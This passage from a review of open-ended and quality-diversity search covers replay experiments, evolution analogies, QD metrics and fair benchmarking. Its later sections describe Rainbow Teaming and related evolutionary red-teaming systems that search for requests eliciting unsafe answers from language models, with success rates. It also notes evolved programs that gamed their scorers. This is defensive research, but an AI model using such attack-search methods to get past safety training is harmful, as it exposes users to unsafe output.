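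In a simpler version of the benchmark, novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever evaluating a robot that crashes into a wall. This would be a demanding test, because Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to begin with robots that crash into different walls.

### Forking a run

Control also depends on how far luck determines the outcome. To measure this, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, copying its complete state, and continuing the copies with different random seeds. If the outcome is a number, such as a harm score, a designer can compare its variance among copies of the same state, V_copies, with its variance among all runs, V_all:

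$$\text{share already settled} = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{copies}}}{V_{\text{all}}}$$

If the variance is 1 among runs forked from the same point and 4 among independent runs, three quarters of the variation was settled by the time of the fork. Forking at several points shows when it was settled.

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) carried out a detailed version of this experiment in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 small programs each for 200 generations. A program had to label a number as small if it was below 1,000, large if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. Only three populations solved the task, while 529 never solved more than 75% of the training cases. Ferguson and Lalejini then restarted each successful population 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared.

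In one population, 1% of restarts from generation 38 succeeded, compared with 40% from generation 39, although the best score was 75% in both generations and the dominant line of descent had not changed. In the second population, the chance of success jumped from 5% to 62% while the best score rose by one point. In the third, the chance of success sometimes fell substantially as the population evolved.

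The probability of a harmful behaviour, like that of a solution, could presumably jump while the score stayed flat. A stopping rule based on the score could also end a run just before such a jump. The population whose chances jumped at generation 39 had reached 75% at generation 28, so a rule that ended runs after ten generations without improvement would have stopped it at generation 38.

Replays cannot be used to steer a search while it runs, because measuring the search's prospects takes longer than letting it finish. Ferguson and Lalejini's experiment needed roughly 36,700 restarts. Replays also reveal little about an outcome that has never occurred, which limits their use for studying catastrophes. Ferguson and Lalejini's search was also directed, because they selected programs for solving the task.

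Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, copied simulations in Flow-Lenia, an artificial-life system in which patterns of simulated matter move and compete for material. Copies that started from exactly the same state and differed only in later randomness soon diverged about as much as runs with different rules. This is a problem for a designer who controls the system mainly through its rules. However, the result comes from one system, and two worlds can differ in every detail and still contain the same kinds of pattern.

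Directed searches are sensitive to small differences too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image-recognition network, changed as little as one parameter in the copy, and trained both with identical data and randomness. When they made the change at the start of training, the networks ended up in different regions of low loss, meaning the loss rose along the straight line between their parameters. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. The networks still reached similar accuracy, so the objective made only their scores repeatable.

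Ferguson and Lalejini saved storage by rerunning their successful populations with the original seeds and recording everything the second time. Searches that use commercial language models are harder to replay. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), eight runs with the same seed and starting samples got different scores on 23 of 120 tasks because the model's responses varied. *Habitats* (2026), which evolves agents' reward functions, likewise seeds its own random numbers but not the language model. Anyone who may want to fork such a search later has to save its full state during the original run.

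### Foxes, toads and bacteria

Living things and human institutions provide evidence on a larger scale. In the best-known breeding experiment, cited by Ecoffet and colleagues, Soviet researchers bred tame foxes from farmed ones in about 30 generations. According to Lyudmila Trut's 1999 account, they let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. This shows that an evolved animal can respond quickly to directed selection. But the breeders could examine every fox, they knew what tameness looked like, and the foxes lived in cages.

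Australia's cane toads were much harder to control. In 1935, officials imported about a hundred, bred them in captivity and released the young in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did not control the beetles, but they multiplied, spread across the north of the country and poisoned native predators. Once they were in the wild, nobody could choose which toads bred or take them back. But we can't judge from famous failures how often releases go wrong. In the 1920s, Australia released a South American moth to control prickly pear cactus, and it worked extremely well.

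Researchers can replay evolution in bacteria, because they can freeze them and revive them later. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviewed 51 evolution experiments and found that similar populations in the same conditions usually improve in similar ways overall, but differ more in their genes and in how they perform in other conditions. The longest of these experiments has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* since 1988. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that over 50,000 generations, the fitness of a typical population rose by about 70%, and two typical populations differed by only a few percent. Half of the 12 populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, so a designer who wants to limit change per step should not let the search set its own mutation rate.

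After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start. When researchers replayed that population's history thousands of times, the ability appeared again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why the ability took so long to evolve. Early on, it was slightly useful, but bacteria that had it lost out to others that had become much better at using glucose. The improvements in using glucose then made the ability harmful, until later mutations made it useful again.

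Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much this result reveals about chance. Their group had selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 such mutants in 2016, some within about a dozen generations. Blount and colleagues reply in effect that this took intense and focused selection. Both can be right, since the innovation was rare when nothing in particular favoured it and fairly easy to get by selecting for it. The lesson for someone setting limits is that the quantity under selection is the most predictable part of the outcome, while a harm that selection neither rewards nor penalises is much harder to foresee.

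Research funding is the closest of these cases to the regulator's position. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund specified projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure. HHMI investigators published an estimated 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations than similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

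HHMI chose its investigators and gave them generous support, so statistical matching may not have removed every difference between the groups. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that indirect incentives can shift what a creative system produces, though with more failures. An unsuccessful biology paper wastes some money and time. The study measured citations and did not measure harm, so it doesn't justify accepting more failures where a single one could be catastrophic.

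## Measuring whether a search has worked

The designer of a directed search states a goal, so the obvious test is whether the search reached it, but the test has to differ from the score that the search optimised. For example, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso used citation counts to compare two ways of funding biologists. Citations would have been a poor test if one of the funders had paid its scientists per citation, because they could have raised the count without doing better research.

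New test data may not be enough to show that a search has worked. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for programs that schedule 300 transactions. The best-scoring program scored five times as well as the baseline by scheduling only three of them. Testing it on new transactions would not have exposed this failure, because the scorer never checked that the schedule was complete. Oved and colleagues found it by running the programs again and counting the scheduled transactions. A separate check is unnecessary when the score measures exactly what the search is meant to achieve. A sound proof checker, for instance, can serve as both the reward and the test.

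An open-ended search has no single target to measure its success against. Woolley and Stanley argue that researchers should judge such a search by the diversity of its discoveries and should not expect it to reach the same result repeatedly. They point out that evolution is no less impressive for never having produced the same organism in two separate lineages.

That is reasonable, but almost any failed search could then be called a success, because every search produces something and someone who looks through the results afterwards can usually find a few that seem interesting. To prevent this, the designer has to decide in advance which differences between results will count, and then compare the search with one that selects at random.

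### Best score, coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually report three numbers for a quality-diversity search, which *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out. The best score belongs to the single best candidate. Coverage is the number of cells the search has filled, often given as a share of all cells. The QD-score adds up the best scores from all the filled cells. If F is the set of filled cells, M the total number of cells and fᵢ the best score in cell i, then

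$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F|}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{i \in F} f_i$$

Here are three runs on a grid of 100 cells, with scores between 0 and 1:

| Run | Cells filled | Average score | Best score | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1% | 0.95 |
| Second | 40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 40% | 24 |
| Third | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 25 |

The first run has the best score, but the second has much higher coverage and QD-score. A designer who needs one fast robot should prefer the first, while someone who wants a choice of gaits in case a leg breaks should prefer the second. The third run has the highest QD-score, although its hundred candidates may all be useless.

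The ranking also depends on which score counts as zero. If we subtract 0.5 from every score, the second run still leads the first by 4 to 0.45, and the third falls to −25. If we subtract 0.6 instead, the first run leads the second by 0.35 to 0. The designer should therefore set the zero point before the search, at the score where a candidate becomes worth having.

QD-scores from different papers are rarely comparable, because researchers rescale them differently. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides by the range before adding the results. Every run needs the same minimum and maximum, because a run with only one filled cell would otherwise have a QD-score of zero divided by zero. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), which evolves bodies for simulated creatures, also divides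 the total by 40, its number of body-shape clusters, so its QD-score can't exceed 1.

Some methods have no grid, and adding up the scores of all their candidates would reward them for finding many similar candidates in a high-scoring region. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) therefore places every method's candidates on a common grid first. *AutoQD* (2025) presents a method that derives its own behaviour space, but evaluates that method and its competitors in a separate space designed by experts.

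The Vendi Score measures variety without a grid. It starts from the similarity between every pair of candidates and estimates how many effectively different ones there are:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of candidates. Forty identical candidates score 1, forty with nothing in common score 40, and two unrelated groups of twenty identical candidates score 2. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports this number alongside coverage. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) also multiplies it by the average score, which makes sense only if that average isn't negative. If the second run's forty candidates amounted to two kinds, its weighted score would be 1.2, barely above the first run's 0.95. Someone still has to choose the measure of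 similarity, though, and that choice matters as much as the choice of grid.

When scores are noisy, the archive tends to keep lucky candidates. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) retests the stored candidates several times and calculates a corrected QD-score. If retesting lowered a run's QD-score from 24 to 18, the correction would be a 25% drop. The repeat tests also show whether a candidate reliably behaves in the way that placed it in its cell.

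### Counting new environments

A search that invents its own tasks may have no fixed set of cells to fill. For Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An obstacle course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers the run had produced so far, including archived ones, and if some walker eventually solved it. The first condition excludes courses that add no challenge, and the second excludes impossible ones. Wang and colleagues used this count to show when the original POET had run out of new challenges.

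*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) takes a rising count of solved environments as a sign that an algorithm is continually producing novel and interesting ones. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) objects that the count can rise without any gain in general ability. A program might generate new mazes forever, each one difficult for the agent at first, and the agent would still only be able to solve mazes. Because an environment counts only after an agent solves it, a better training algorithm can also raise the count without any improvement in the environments.

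*OMNI-EPIC* adds a third condition, that a language model judges the task interesting compared with those already solved. The system did significantly better than its controls on this measure, but it already uses nearly the same judgment to decide which tasks to keep, so the test overlaps with what the search selects for. The system also covered significantly more of a grid of task types. This evidence is more independent, although the long runs that produced it simulated the agents' learning.

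### Using an observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by what an observer can predict and learn, so measuring it requires an actual observer. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) uses a neural network as the observer and scores a picture by how much the network's error falls as it learns from that picture:

$$\text{score} = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

A picture's score is the amount by which the observer's error on it falls after learning. For example, a frame of television noise whose error stays at 5 would score 0, as would a familiar picture whose error stays at 1. An unfamiliar but regular picture whose error falls from 5 to 2 would score 3. This is close to Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement in prediction. In this system the score also trains the program that makes the pictures, so an independent test would need a different observer.

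Novelty alone is simpler to measure. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an image model to compare each frame of a simulation with all earlier frames, then subtracts the highest similarity from 1. Its method raised this score by 0.009 ± 0.004. The increase is probably real, but it is hard to know whether a person would notice it. The score also doesn't measure whether there is anything to learn from the new frames.

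*TerraLingua* uses a language model to describe the groups, customs and inventions of a simulated society from its records, but doesn't feed those descriptions back into the simulation. Most systems that use a model as a judge also use its judgements to steer the search, which creates an incentive to score well on the measure used to evaluate it.

People are the most important observers for many purposes, but they forget. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so a longer reading history no longer helps. A finite run also can't show that novelty will continue forever. Rising rewards don't show that a search is open-ended either. Zhu and Van Roy show that an environment can offer unlimited reward without being open-ended, because the agent must also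 keep needing new information to improve.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between two searches should meet five conditions:

- **Equal evaluations and computation.** These can differ a great deal. In the searches that Oved and colleagues examined, each program that evolution proposed cost 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, partly because the prompt included earlier programs. A program written from the task description alone cost 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of programs would give evolution about six times the budget.
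- **A control that selects at random.** In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal looked like a weak but usable method until random scores did just as well.
- **Repeated runs.** A single run may be lucky, and the best method for one run may not be the best for forty.
- **A behaviour space chosen beforehand.** Otherwise researchers can pick the features on which their method happened to produce the most variety.
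- **Tests on unseen tasks.** These matter most when researchers claim that a search has produced general skills or useful stepping stones.

Which search strategy scores best can depend on how many times each is run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. On a task about broadcasting data cheaply, EvoX had the lowest expected score from a single run but the highest when each strategy kept the best of 40 runs. On transaction scheduling, another strategy did best with about 40 iterations per run, so the remaining budget would have been better used for more runs than for longer ones.

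An example from Gideoni and colleagues shows that the better method can depend on the number of runs. One method always scores 20%. Another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time, so it averages slightly more, 20.8%. Someone who can do only one run should probably choose the first, which scores higher 90% of the time. Someone who can do ten and check the results should choose the second, which has a 65% chance of at least one perfect score. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often a run of one method beats a run of the other. When they did this for procedures that answer mathematics questions, ShinkaEvolve beat random sampling 49% of the time.

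Repeating a run can take a lot of computing time. One run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Gideoni and colleagues suggest saving money by testing all candidates briefly and retesting only the most promising ones at length. They estimate that this would halve the cost in their setting.

### A strong comparison and a weak one

The comparison by tokens is one of the strongest so far, while the attempt to re-evolve the Picbreeder images is much weaker:

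| Condition | Oved and colleagues (by tokens) | Woolley and Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Equal computation | yes, counted in tokens | no |
| Random control | independent samples, but no random choice of parents | none |
| Repeated runs | 40 per strategy and task | 20 per target, but only one Picbreeder |
| Behaviour space chosen beforehand | none, compares only best scores | none, and chose targets after their discovery |
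| Unseen tasks | none | none |

Oved and colleagues compared 600 runs of the three evolutionary strategies with 8,000 independently sampled programs per task. With equal tokens and without the programs that exploited the scorers, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. On transaction scheduling, the largest advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. The other three comparisons were all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where evolution's advantage was 23 to 28%. Repeatedly improving a good program seems to help on that problem, while on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

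These margins would probably be larger in longer searches. The comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out, and by then sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution had not. The study also measured only the best score, so it can't show whether an archive's variety is useful for anything beyond producing one good program.

To test Picbreeder fairly, Woolley and Stanley would have needed to specify what it should find before anyone used it, and then run it more than once.

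### When a benchmark becomes the goal

A benchmark can become an objective even if no program trains on it. Researchers keep the changes that raise its score, and other groups build on the highest-scoring methods, so the field behaves like a directed search with the benchmark as its explicit incentive. Woolley and Stanley worry that evolutionary computation has become such a search by judging algorithms mainly on whether they reach preset targets, and so may have overlooked algorithms that are good at discovering other things.

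OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a set of 500 software problems that professional developers had checked, and it became a standard test of coding ability. By February 2026 the company no longer considered it useful, because problems had leaked and tests were faulty.

Because of the faulty tests, a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect memory more than skill. If the tests for 10% of the problems rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score 90%. A model could score higher only by reproducing details that those tests happened to require, which would be easiest if it had seen the answers. Progress lower on the scale was more meaningful, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains there carried over to other exercises.

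Sheth and colleagues want safety benchmarks for open-ended systems to evolve alongside the systems. That would keep the benchmarks useful for longer, but scores from different versions would not be directly comparable. Developers can keep a private, fixed set of problems for comparisons over time and use a search to look for failures that the fixed set misses.

### Archives of varied failures

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to search for requests that lead a language model to give unsafe answers. Its archive is a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request. The program picks a stored request and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the request to suit that cell. Another model compares the answers to the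 new request and the one already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever request led to the less safe answer.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored requests worked against two Llama models that were among the safest publicly available at the time. Samvelyan and colleagues then trained one of them, Llama 2, to refuse requests from 12 archives and tested it on a fixed set of 300 requests from three others. The share that worked fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the requests in the new archive worked, so the model had become much safer, but far less so than the fixed set indicated.

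They also tested whether the archive helped, and found that success rates were lower when the program ignored stored requests or could only rewrite a request within its own cell. In a harmless version that looked for trivia questions a model gets wrong, the archive raised coverage from 90% to 97%. These comparisons isolate the archive's effect better than most tests of code evolution do, although each used only three runs.

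A full grid can still contain many near-copies. Without a filter to reject rewrites too similar to their parents, 99% of the requests worked, but the same effective requests filled many cells. Adding the filter lowered the success rate to 92% and cut a measure of overlap in wording from 0.79 to 0.42. The filtered archive is more useful for finding different faults, despite its lower success rate.

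The number of failures found also depends heavily on the judge. On a fixed list of 100 harmful behaviours, one automated judge counted 41 as elicited by Rainbow Teaming, and another counted only seven. An earlier method using the same language model scored 11 and one with the same judges. In a cybersecurity test, an automated judge counted every stored request as a success, while human experts accepted 80 to 94% of them.

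Newer systems change how the archive works. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several requests per cell and reports better results than Rainbow Teaming. For a fairer comparison, it also tests versions limited to one request per cell. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over general strategies instead of exact wording. Its archive is smaller, but its labels are easier for developers to read and sort. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups requests by how compatible their texts are instead of using a fixed grid. Success rates from these systems are comparable only if they attack the same model and use the same judge, and even then a method may succeed by repeating similar attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the variety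 of attacks alongside their success rate.

### Tests that a model invents

Rainbow Teaming can only fill categories its designers listed. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) removes this limit by having one language model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks, writes a new one with instructions and a scoring method, and discards it if it is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the archive. The subject tries each task that is kept several times. The archive records tasks the subject consistently solves as capabilities and tasks it consistently fails as failures.

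With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. But it left "dog" in the sentence when a task from the scientist was to reverse the words, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat". Few people would think of including such an easy task in a benchmark for advanced models. About 20% of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, compared with 27% over the whole run, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

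The number of discoveries depends on both the model that sets the tasks (the scientist) and the model being tested (the subject). When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 set tasks for GPT-4o, Claude produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, and many of the tasks were more unusual. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks that GPT-4o set for itself to be clear and valid. The automated scoring mostly agreed with human scoring, but it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One of the published successes involves an object that can't exist. The task is to describe the object from its front, side and top views, but as written, the front view makes it seven units tall and the side view makes it five. Lu and colleagues nevertheless present GPT-4o's answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

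They also gave the 1,330 tasks to a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which did much worse than GPT-4o on problems with several steps but came closer to it in creative writing. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o, because the scientist had adjusted the difficulty to suit it. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) compares models with less testing. It has a language model divide a subject into separate abilities, then concentrates tests where a model's performance is most uncertain. This revealed differences between models in particular areas that did not show in their overall scores.
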